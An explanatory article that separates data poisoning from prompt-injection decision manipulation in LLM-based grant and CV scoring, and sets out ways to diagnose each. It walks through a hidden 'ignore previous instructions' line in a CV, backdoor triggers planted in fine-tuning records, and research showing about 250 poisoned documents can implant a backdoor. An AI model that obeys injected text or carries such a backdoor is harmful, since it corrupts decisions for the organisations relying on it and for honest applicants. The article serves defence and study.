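# Data poisoning and decision manipulation in LLM-based analysis: how they differ and how each is measured

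## How training text and input text shape a language model's judgment

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each word or word fragment (a *token*) in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Organisations now use such models to score grant applications and research papers, screen job applicants, grade essays and summarise evidence. Someone who wants a different verdict can try to get it in two ways. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering text that a model learns from (its training data) so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Decision manipulation* means altering text that a model reads while judging a case, so that its output shifts without any change to the model itself. Security researchers class both as adversarial machine learning, a field that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) surveyed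 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

The model computes $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. Here $\theta$ is the model's *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. Data poisoning changes these weights. Decision manipulation instead changes the *context*, the tokens before $x_t$. The context is all the text the model has for one answer, including its instructions and the document it is to judge.

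### How training sets the weights

Most commercial developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of developing its family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pre-training comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model computes probabilities for the next token in real text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Formally, it lowers the loss $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, averaged over the training text. In this stage, Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, including a large collection of academic PDFs. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on 50 or 100 billion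 more to accustom it to long documents.

Pretraining produces a base model. It has learned a great deal about the patterns of text, but if given a grant application, it may write another page of it. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions by training it on pairs of a prompt and a good response, again with next-token prediction. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on such comparisons, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation fine-tunes the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces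 the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is right.

These later stages use far less text than pre-training. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 preference pairs, 80% of the set for one Olmo 3 model, and excluded any longer than 2,048 tokens. Those pairs contain at most about 430 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the pre-training text. Yet post-training gives the model its way of answering, including its readiness to follow instructions in its context.

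Outsiders write much of the text used at every stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists among the model's training data public web pages collected by the company's crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The company also uses crowd workers to choose between answers. An organisation that buys access to the finished model may fine-tune it further on its own records.

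Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, even if the model scores ten thousand applications. Those applications affect the weights only if someone later adds them to a training set.

### One context for the instructions and the document

An imaginary research funder uses a model to score grant applications from 0 to 10 and funds those that score 7 or above. For each application, the funder's software assembles a single string of text. The string begins with the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions in ordinary prose to act as an expert reviewer, score the application against given criteria, and reply with a number and a paragraph of reasons. The application comes next. If the system also searches a *retrieval store*, a collection of documents, it adds the relevant passages it finds to the same string.

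Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from hiring. An employer's prompt asks for a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV follows as data. The employer trusts the prompt and has no reason to trust the CV, but nothing in the combined text enforces that difference. Between "Education" and "Experience", the candidate can add a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. The candidate can hide the sentence from human readers by setting it in white type on a white page. Such a sentence is *injected text*, which is text that someone places in a document to change the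 model's assessment.

A sentence in a CV can act as a command because of how the model represents words. The first layer replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. The word "score" gets the same list whether the funder or the applicant wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system is supposed to execute its instructions and process its data, but a conventional embedding carries no information about which role a word has. The model has to infer the role from the surrounding text.

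Later layers combine information across the string through *attention*, in which the new value at one position is a weighted sum over the positions the model can draw on. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum according to who supplied the text. Leaving out the index for the layer, it reads

$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

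where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $\alpha_{cj}$ is how much position $c$ draws on position $j$, and $W_V$ is a matrix of weights. $T$ marks the positions that hold trusted text and $U$ those that hold untrusted text. Both parts pass through the same matrix and end up in the same total. If $c$ is the position from which the model is about to produce the score, the applicant's words enter that number by the same arithmetic as the funder's.

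The funder wants the application's text to influence the score up to a point, since a score that did not depend on the application would be worthless. But post-training has made the model responsive to instructions in general, and only wording and position indicate whose instructions it should follow. Developers can put markers around the document, add a warning to the system prompt, or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends markers and warnings as good engineering practice, but states that they do not create a hard security boundary.

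Older technologies had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new signalling standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the one for a name. Parameterised queries fixed this by preventing the database engine from interpreting the field's contents as a command.

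In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database engine treats instructions and data as distinct, so a programmer can keep them apart. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training and markers add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying mechanism lacks.

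Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a theorem. Imagine an observer who sees one vector from inside the model and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate anyone could achieve is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vector and 0 if they produce every vector equally often. Instructions and applications both contain words like "the" and "should", so at the first layer TV is below 1 and some guesses must be wrong. In deeper layers each vector also reflects the words around it, and there the preprint assumes an overlap without proving one. The argument is only against a guarantee of perfect separation. An error rate above zero can still be tiny, and the argument gives no estimate of how often a particular model will obey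 a sentence in a grant application.

A token does not need to have the same embedding in instructions and in data. Zverev and colleagues propose rotating the embedding of every data token by grouping its numbers into pairs and turning each pair by 90 degrees. "Score" in the application would then start out as a different vector from "score" in the system prompt, though the model would still have to learn in training how to use the difference. The rotation would not stop an applicant who gives no orders but invents an impressive track record, because the funder wants the model to take track records into account.

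### From document to decision

Producing the score is one step in LLM-based analysis, and the steps before and after the model matter as much as the model itself.

An application usually arrives as a PDF, and software has to extract its text, which tends to remove colour, type size and layout. A program that copies the characters stored in the file will include white-on-white text, which then looks like any other sentence, while one that works from an image of the page may miss it, as a person would. Developers also convert PDFs to text when they prepare training data (the academic PDFs in Olmo 3 went in as plain text), so the same file can end up in a model's context or in its training set.

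The software then puts the extracted text into the model's context with a rubric, which lists the criteria and gives the scale, and the model produces its output. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes an Open University project that set out to test models in four roles: screening out weak proposals, serving as a third reviewer, combining other reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality. Depending on the role, the output may be a label, a full review, a summary or a score. A system that compares applications with one another produces a ranking.

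Finally, a person or a rule acts on the output, and practice varies widely. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain piloted AI prescreening (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*). According to Science|Business, a specially trained model screened out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and two human reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair. The US Department of Labor runs a tool that reviews grant documents for anomalies and delays. A department document quoted in FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* describes the tool's findings as advisory. UKRI, the UK's national research funding agency, plans to start with a retrospective trial that compares a model's conclusions on past applications with its assessors' decisions, so the trial won't affect any applicant's funding.

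*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes an extreme case of reliance on a model's answers. In 2025, two staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency entered descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT, asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and used the answers wholesale to terminate more than 1,400 grants. Nobody had tampered with the descriptions, but with so little review of the answers, a sentence that changed ChatGPT's answer about a grant would very likely have changed the outcome.

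The imaginary funder applies a threshold here. Scores of 4 and 6 lead to the same decision, but 6.9 and 7.1 lead to different ones, so an applicant just below the threshold needs only a slightly higher score to pass.

### Where an applicant could interfere

The application itself is the easier target because its author controls every word and needs no access to the funder's systems. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control, the ability to modify material that a model will read at runtime. The injected text might be an instruction to award a score of 9, or hidden keywords that match the rubric. It affects the model only while it is in the context and leaves the weights unchanged for the next application.

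Training data control, in the same taxonomy, is the power to insert or modify training examples. Suppose the funder fine-tunes its model each year on past applications and the scores that human panels gave them. An applicant who could insert doctored records into that set might bias the model towards a research method or an institution. More subtly, the applicant could try to create a *backdoor*, behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when a *trigger* (a word, phrase or other pattern) is present. If several doctored records contain the odd phrase "tessellated inquiry" and all carry a score of 9, the model may learn to give high marks whenever the phrase appears and to score everything else as usual, in which case the funder would not detect the backdoor by checking the model on ordinary applications.

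To use the backdoor, the applicant still has to write "tessellated inquiry" in a later application. The phrase contains no instruction or claim about the research, so a model trained on clean data would be unlikely to reward it. Getting the doctored records into the training set is the hard part, because applicants do not normally write their own scores into a funder's archive. Pre-training data is easier to reach, since anyone can publish a web page that a crawler may collect, but such a page is less likely to affect how the model applies this funder's rubric.

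## How to tell data poisoning from decision manipulation

Suppose the funder finds that a mediocre application scored 9. The applicant may have hidden an instruction in it, or someone may have doctored the records on which the funder fine-tuned its model. The score looks the same either way, but the funder can delete a hidden instruction and score the application again, whereas doctored records may force it to replace the model and recheck every score the model has given.

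### Official definitions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goal, but this doesn't distinguish data poisoning from *indirect prompt injection*. Indirect prompt injection means placing text in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf, usually so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. They list both as integrity violations, attacks that make a system do its job badly and produce output that suits the attacker. The two differ in their timing and in the capability the attacker needs, which is training data control for poisoning and resource control for indirect prompt injection.

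The same taxonomy has a separate class, direct prompting attacks, for attackers who are the system's main user. A student who hides an instruction in an essay carries out an indirect injection if a teacher uploads the essay to a grading tool, but a direct attack if the student uploads it. Decision manipulation covers both, along with hidden keywords and invented experience, which contain no instructions.

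The EU AI Act draws a similar distinction. Article 15(5) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for university admissions or credit checks, to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and model evasion among the attacks that providers must address. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that data poisoning manipulates training data, model poisoning manipulates the trained model, and evasion manipulates the inputs. A hidden sentence in a CV fits the description of evasion. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive, so the omission probably matters little.

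The security industry's best-known list of risks separates poisoning from decision manipulation less clearly. The list, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), ranks the ten most serious risks to applications that use language models. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. Embedding converts text into numerical vectors. If those vectors index a retrieval store, altering them changes which passages reach the context but not the language model's weights. In one of the entry's example scenarios, an attacker biases a model's outputs "by manipulating training data or using prompt injection techniques", which puts both attacks under the heading of poisoning.

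OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security-training company, describes the harm in the new poisoning entry as "baked in" rather than injected at runtime. This distinction is not clean, because the entry now also covers retrieval, which happens at runtime. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a security vendor, reports that the poisoning entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning and that the prompt injection entry now extends to text that persists in a system's memory. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings still have their own entry. Planting a false page in a retrieval store could plausibly fall under any of the three entries.

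The choice of label also affects the evidence. Invicti reports that OWASP checked its members' votes against incident data for the first time, using 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident counts alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. It stayed first because the vote makes up three-quarters of the score. OWASP attributes the low count to defenders stopping most attempts. That may be right, but the count also depends on which category an analyst chooses for each case. Some cases are also unlikely to reach a vulnerability database, such as a CV whose hidden text won someone an interview.

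### Looser uses of "poisoning"

Outside official taxonomies, "poisoning" often covers attacks on a deployed model as well as attacks on its training. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of a job seeker who uploads a "poisoned resume" that instructs the model to recommend the candidate, which doesn't affect the model's training. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* extends "model poisoning" to malicious inputs to a deployed model, while acknowledging that the term traditionally refers to training. *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to language-model systems by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), notes that researchers also often use the related terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" (getting a model past its safety restrictions) interchangeably.

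*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, deliberately defines poisoning broadly, to include the manipulation of training datasets, pre-trained models and "upstream knowledge repositories". It focuses on attacks whose victims never see the original manipulation and encounter it later in a search result or a model's answer. Under this definition, a doctored Wikipedia article is poisoning whether a developer trains on it or a system retrieves it. This grouping makes sense for a government worried about foreign influence, since the adversary and the article are the same in both cases. It is much less useful to a funder who has to decide between deleting a sentence and retraining a model.

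### The four-way comparison

Suppose the funder can obtain two copies of its model that differ only in that one learned from the suspect records and the other did not. It also prepares two versions of one application, which differ only in the suspect text. It then scores both versions with both copies. Call the scores $S_{CO}$, $S_{CA}$, $S_{PO}$ and $S_{PA}$, where C and P stand for the clean and the poisoned model and O and A for the original and the altered document. Three differences separate the possible causes:

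$$\text{text effect} = S_{CA} - S_{CO}$$

$$\text{training effect} = S_{PO} - S_{CO}$$

$$\text{joint effect} = (S_{PA} - S_{PO}) - (S_{CA} - S_{CO})$$

The joint effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is the extra influence that the text has on the poisoned model beyond its influence on the clean one. The three effects add up to the whole change, so that $S_{PA}$ equals $S_{CO}$ plus all three. With invented scores out of 10, the main patterns look like this:

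| Clean, original | Clean, altered | Poisoned, original | Poisoned, altered | Text effect | Training effect | Joint effect | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Decision manipulation |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | General poisoning |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Backdoor |

If the scores are 5, 8, 5 and 8, the text raises the score by three points on both models, so the suspect records aren't the cause. If they are 5, 5, 7 and 7, the poisoned model scores both versions two points higher and the text has no effect. A backdoor gives 5, 5, 5 and 9, because the score rises only when a poisoned model processes a document that contains the trigger.

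Real cases can combine these effects. If a clean model scores a text 5 without the hidden instruction and 7 with it, and a poisoned model scores it 6 and 10, the text effect is 2, the training effect is 1 and the joint effect is 2. The instruction would have worked on a clean model, but the poisoning raised the score by 1 even without the instruction and increased the instruction's effect from 2 points to 4.

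The joint effect can be misleading if an application already scores well, because the scale stops at 10 and leaves the score too little room to rise. For example, scores of 6, 9, 8 and 10 produce a joint effect of −1 only because the poisoned model could not give an 11. Using an application with a middling score avoids this problem. Models can also give the same document different scores on different runs, so each of the four scores should be an average over several runs.

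The choice of altered text matters more. If the poisoned records trained the model to reward "tessellated inquiry" and the altered application contains a hidden instruction but not that phrase, the scores will be 5, 8, 5 and 8. The funder will correctly diagnose decision manipulation but miss the backdoor. A trigger may also be something that honest applicants write, such as the name of a university. Both versions of an application from that university would contain the name, so the scores would be 5, 5, 7 and 7, as if the model raised everyone's score. Running the comparison on applications from other universities would show that it doesn't.

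The comparison shows where a change in score came from, but not whether anyone did anything wrong. An applicant who adds a genuine new publication also produces a text effect, and a funder that fine-tunes on better records also produces a training effect. The comparison also cannot distinguish doctored training data from doctored weights, because both show up as a training effect or a joint effect. Vassilev and colleagues use the term model poisoning only for attacks that alter the model directly, for instance when an attacker publishes a malicious pre-trained model for others to download.

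One document can also manipulate a decision and later poison a model. Suppose a hidden instruction raises an application's score from 5 to 8 this year, and the funder adds the application and its score to next year's fine-tuning records. The applicant has manipulated one decision and may also have poisoned the next model, without any access to the funder's archive. Nolte and colleagues discuss systems that learn online, updating their parameters continuously as new data arrives. In such a system, the two steps could be minutes apart, and attacks can't be divided into those before and after deployment. We can still ask whether a particular score changed because of the text in the context or because of a change in the weights.

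### Checks without a clean copy of the model

The funder could run the full comparison on its own fine-tuning, because it has the records and can retrain without the suspect ones. It could not do this for a commercial model's pre-training, and a rejected applicant or a journalist could not do it at all. They have only one model, in an unknown state, and can run only a few less demanding checks.

Investigators can start by removing the suspect text, running the same model again, and comparing its scores for the altered and original documents. The difference is the text effect if the model is clean, or the text effect plus the joint effect if it is poisoned. In the poisoned case, this test can't separate the two effects. A fall in the score from 9 to 5 therefore shows that the text mattered, but not whether it worked as an instruction or as a trigger.

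The wording of a suspicious input can suggest which attack was used, but it is not conclusive. A sentence that demands a score of 9 would probably work on a clean model, while an odd phrase with no evident meaning suggests a backdoor. However, an odd phrase can also work without poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that automatically search for strings that push a model towards a desired response whatever the rest of the input contains, and these strings need not read like instructions.

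If the score stays at 7 after the removal, the text was not the cause, but the model may still score every application too high, or the application may deserve a 7. The tester also has to make sure the text is gone. HackerDNA points out that attackers can write instructions in zero-width and other invisible Unicode characters, so deleting only the visible text may leave the instructions in place. Editing the extracted text that the model receives is safer.

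Starting a fresh session tests whether something earlier in the conversation influenced the answer. If a chatbot praises an application after an hour of discussion but gives it a 5 in a new conversation, the cause was probably in the old conversation, though the tester should repeat both runs to rule out chance. If the score stays high, the cause could be in the document, the system prompt or the weights. It could also be in stored memory or a retrieval store, because text an attacker plants there persists across sessions, as Invicti notes. A session is therefore only fresh if the tester has switched off memory and retrieval, which not every product allows.

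The remaining check is to give both versions of the document to another model. If the suspect text raises the score there too, nobody needs a backdoor in the original model to explain the effect. If it has no effect there, a backdoor becomes more likely but is far from proven, since the other developer may simply have trained its model to resist such instructions better. The tester should compare changes in score and ignore the levels. A model that gives the original application 7 where another gives it 5 may just be a softer marker. With the suspect model as 1 and the other as 2, the useful quantity is

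$$(S_{1A} - S_{1O}) - (S_{2A} - S_{2O})$$

which has the same form as the joint effect, with an unrelated model standing in for the clean copy. It therefore also picks up every other difference between the two models.

The other model should not be built on the same base model as the suspect one, because both could carry the same backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Even separately developed models may have learned from the same poisoned web page.

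These checks work well for confirming decision manipulation, because the tester can insert and remove the text and see whether the score changes. They can only make poisoning more or less plausible. All of them will miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, and OWASP warns that backdoors are hard to test for. Stronger evidence requires access to the training data or the weights. Vassilev and colleagues mention attempts to find backdoors by studying a model's internal workings, which someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot do.

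### Access, persistence, reach and repair

An applicant already controls the document. If the funder uses a commercial model, the applicant can also buy access to it and adjust the hidden sentence until it works, though without the funder's exact prompt. A poisoner who has found a way into a training set still has to wait for someone to train on it, and hope that the material gets through filtering and has the intended effect. A backdoor also requires access to the document, unless the applicants the attacker is targeting will write the trigger anyway.

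Injected text stays in the file, so a second assessment of the same file will probably go wrong in the same way. The next application is unaffected unless the system has stored the text in memory or a retrieval store. Poisoned weights stay poisoned until someone changes them. A backdoor can also lie dormant, and Hershkovitz worries that attackers will plant one well before the crisis in which they mean to use it.

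The two attacks differ in how many decisions they affect. A hidden instruction normally changes one verdict, although in a ranking or under a fixed budget it also takes a place from an honest competitor. General poisoning of the funder's model affects every funding application. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such poisoning in a base model can affect a wide range of systems that other organisations have built on it. A backdoor in the same model might have no visible effect on nearly all of those systems.

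A manipulated decision is simple to repair once someone has found the text responsible. The funder deletes the text, rescores the application, and searches the other applications for similar passages. A poisoned model can't be repaired this way. According to HackerDNA, the remedies are to revalidate the data, retrain or replace the model. Hershkovitz considers the alternatives to retraining, such as pruning parts of a model or making it unlearn particular data, immature and costly. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean records is inexpensive, but a backdoor may survive it.

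Good records make retraining easier. OWASP recommends version control for datasets, which would let the funder find when the doctored records arrived and return to a model from before that date. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of web-scale datasets also publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data that a downloader can recompute and compare. The comparison shows whether a web page's content has changed since the publisher listed it, but not whether the content was already doctored by then.

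Decision manipulation is easy to undo but likely to recur. Deleting the sentence that one applicant used to manipulate the model leaves it just as susceptible to the next attempt, and HackerDNA reports that OWASP acknowledges in its guidance that no method reliably prevents prompt injection. Retraining on verified records can permanently remove a poisoner's influence, provided that the funder has found all the bad records and started from a sound base model.

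## Data poisoning: how it works and how it is measured

The fewer doctored records an attacker needs, the harder they are for the funder to find. Researchers used to state the number needed as a percentage of the training data, which made very large datasets look safe. In 2025 experiments with a simple backdoor, about 250 documents were enough for datasets that differed in size by a factor of more than twenty.

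### How planted text changes a model

An attacker begins by placing text where a developer will collect it. Wikipedia is an obvious target, because most developers train on it and anyone can edit it. It also releases copies of its full contents on a regular schedule, so a false edit made just before a release may stay in the copy after volunteers have corrected the live page. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could change 6.5% of English Wikipedia with well-timed edits. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for the open models in the study, so those edits would make up a little under 0.3% of that data.

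Some other datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an address whose owner has let it lapse. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. LAION-400M lists some 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

Training then treats the planted documents like any others. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss that training lowers as a weighted sum. If poisoned text makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, it is

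$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

The second term can matter even when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. Suppose that no clean document contains the phrase "tessellated inquiry". The clean loss then barely depends on the model's output after that phrase, so clean training does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. This can only be part of the explanation, since the model must still encounter the phrase often enough in training to learn from it, but it suggests why adding clean text need not dilute a backdoor. A false claim about a well-covered subject should be harder to plant, because the model also learns from many accurate pages on it.

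### Degraded output, false beliefs and backdoors

The crudest outcome is a model that is worse at everything. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt, and compared their *perplexity* on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Their measure of damage is

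$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

so a rise in perplexity from 20 to 21 gives 0.05. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$. They prove that under fairly general smoothness conditions $a$ should be 2, which would mean that a tenfold cut in the poison reduces the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they fitted were not whole numbers, and they drifted with the size of the model and the length of training. To study this general decline they used larger poisoned shares than backdoor researchers do. An applicant has little to gain from it in any case, because it would make the funder's scores less reliable for everyone.

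Poisoning can also leave a model fluent and mostly accurate but wrong on chosen subjects. Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset and obtained models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, but gives no figure for the increase. The most widely used open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The team also showed that an attacker could hide fabricated articles in a web page's code, where readers would not see them but a crawler might collect them.

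An expert user may eventually notice a false belief because it affects anyone who asks about the subject, but a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

### What researchers measure

Experimenters first report how much poison went in. If $N$ poisoned documents average $t$ tokens each and the whole dataset has $T$ tokens, the poisoned share is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{N t}{T}$$

$N$ is the better guide to the attacker's workload, and $\varepsilon$ to how thinly the poison is spread.

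Researchers then measure the attack success rate, which is the proportion of inputs with the trigger that produce what the attacker wanted, and run the same inputs without the trigger. Some also test phrases similar to the trigger. If "tessellated enquiries" also activates the funder's backdoor, the backdoor is imprecise and someone is more likely to discover it by accident. Ordinary benchmarks show whether the model has lost ability elsewhere, since such a loss might prompt its developer to investigate.

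These numbers mean little without a second model trained in the same way on clean data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned a safety filter, a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The attack succeeded when the filter passed an unsafe prompt as safe. Its success rate was 83% after the poisoning but already 45% before it, so the poison added 38 points. Testing a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger, also provides the four scores for the funder's four-way comparison.

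Definitions of success also vary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mainly reports whether the planted behaviour appears at least once in 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying. If a behaviour appears in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 is about 81%, because $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. For a funder that scores each application once, the relevant figure would be 5%.

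Finally, researchers train the poisoned model further on clean data and test it again, because a backdoor that disappears in post-training is of little use to an attacker.

### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in the pre-training data could survive the steps that turn a base model into a chatbot. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation with clean data. They tested four attacks, each on separate models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong.

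The gibberish attack worked best. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if another model gave it a perplexity above 100. Some poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, but without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from clean models' output. Poisoned models with more than a billion weights also leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The backdoor for harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after post-training, although the trigger often made the answers incoherent.

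The fourth attack most resembles a biased reviewer. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of 100 comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable. They put 40 questions from each set into the poisoned text, with answers favouring the attacker's choice, and kept the other 10 for testing. On these unseen questions, the poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's choice more than clean models did. A funder's model might be poisoned to favour one university over another in a similar way, though the study did not test scoring.

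The gibberish attack still survived post-training when the poison was reduced to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. However, every model had trained on the same number of tokens, 100 billion, so the results could not show whether the attack depended on the poison's share of the data or on the number of poisoned tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, designed their experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so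 larger models also trained on more clean text. The two smallest sizes had extra runs on half and double that amount. The team trained every configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, three times each, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents was meant to make the model produce nonsense after the trigger but write normally otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity per token of the continuations. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

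The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and largest models, trained on 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, the poisoned shares are

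$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\% \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The poisoned documents make up about one in 29,000 training tokens for the smallest model and one in 619,000 for the largest. If the attack's success depended on this share, it should have taken more than 5,000 poisoned documents to affect the largest model as much as the smallest.

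Gibberish is an unusual target because it means a total collapse of the model's output, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies from many points in its training. Success again tracked the number of poisoned documents, even when their share of the training data varied. But the model needed more poisoned documents when many arrived in the same batch, the group of documents that a training program processes before each adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters, but did not test this. Accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

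### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

The funder's own archive is fine-tuning data, and here the numbers are smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received a compliant answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate. The formula they fitted to the results is

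$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$. To reach 80% success, it requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many formulas behave alike over the range they studied, so this one is best read as a description of their results.

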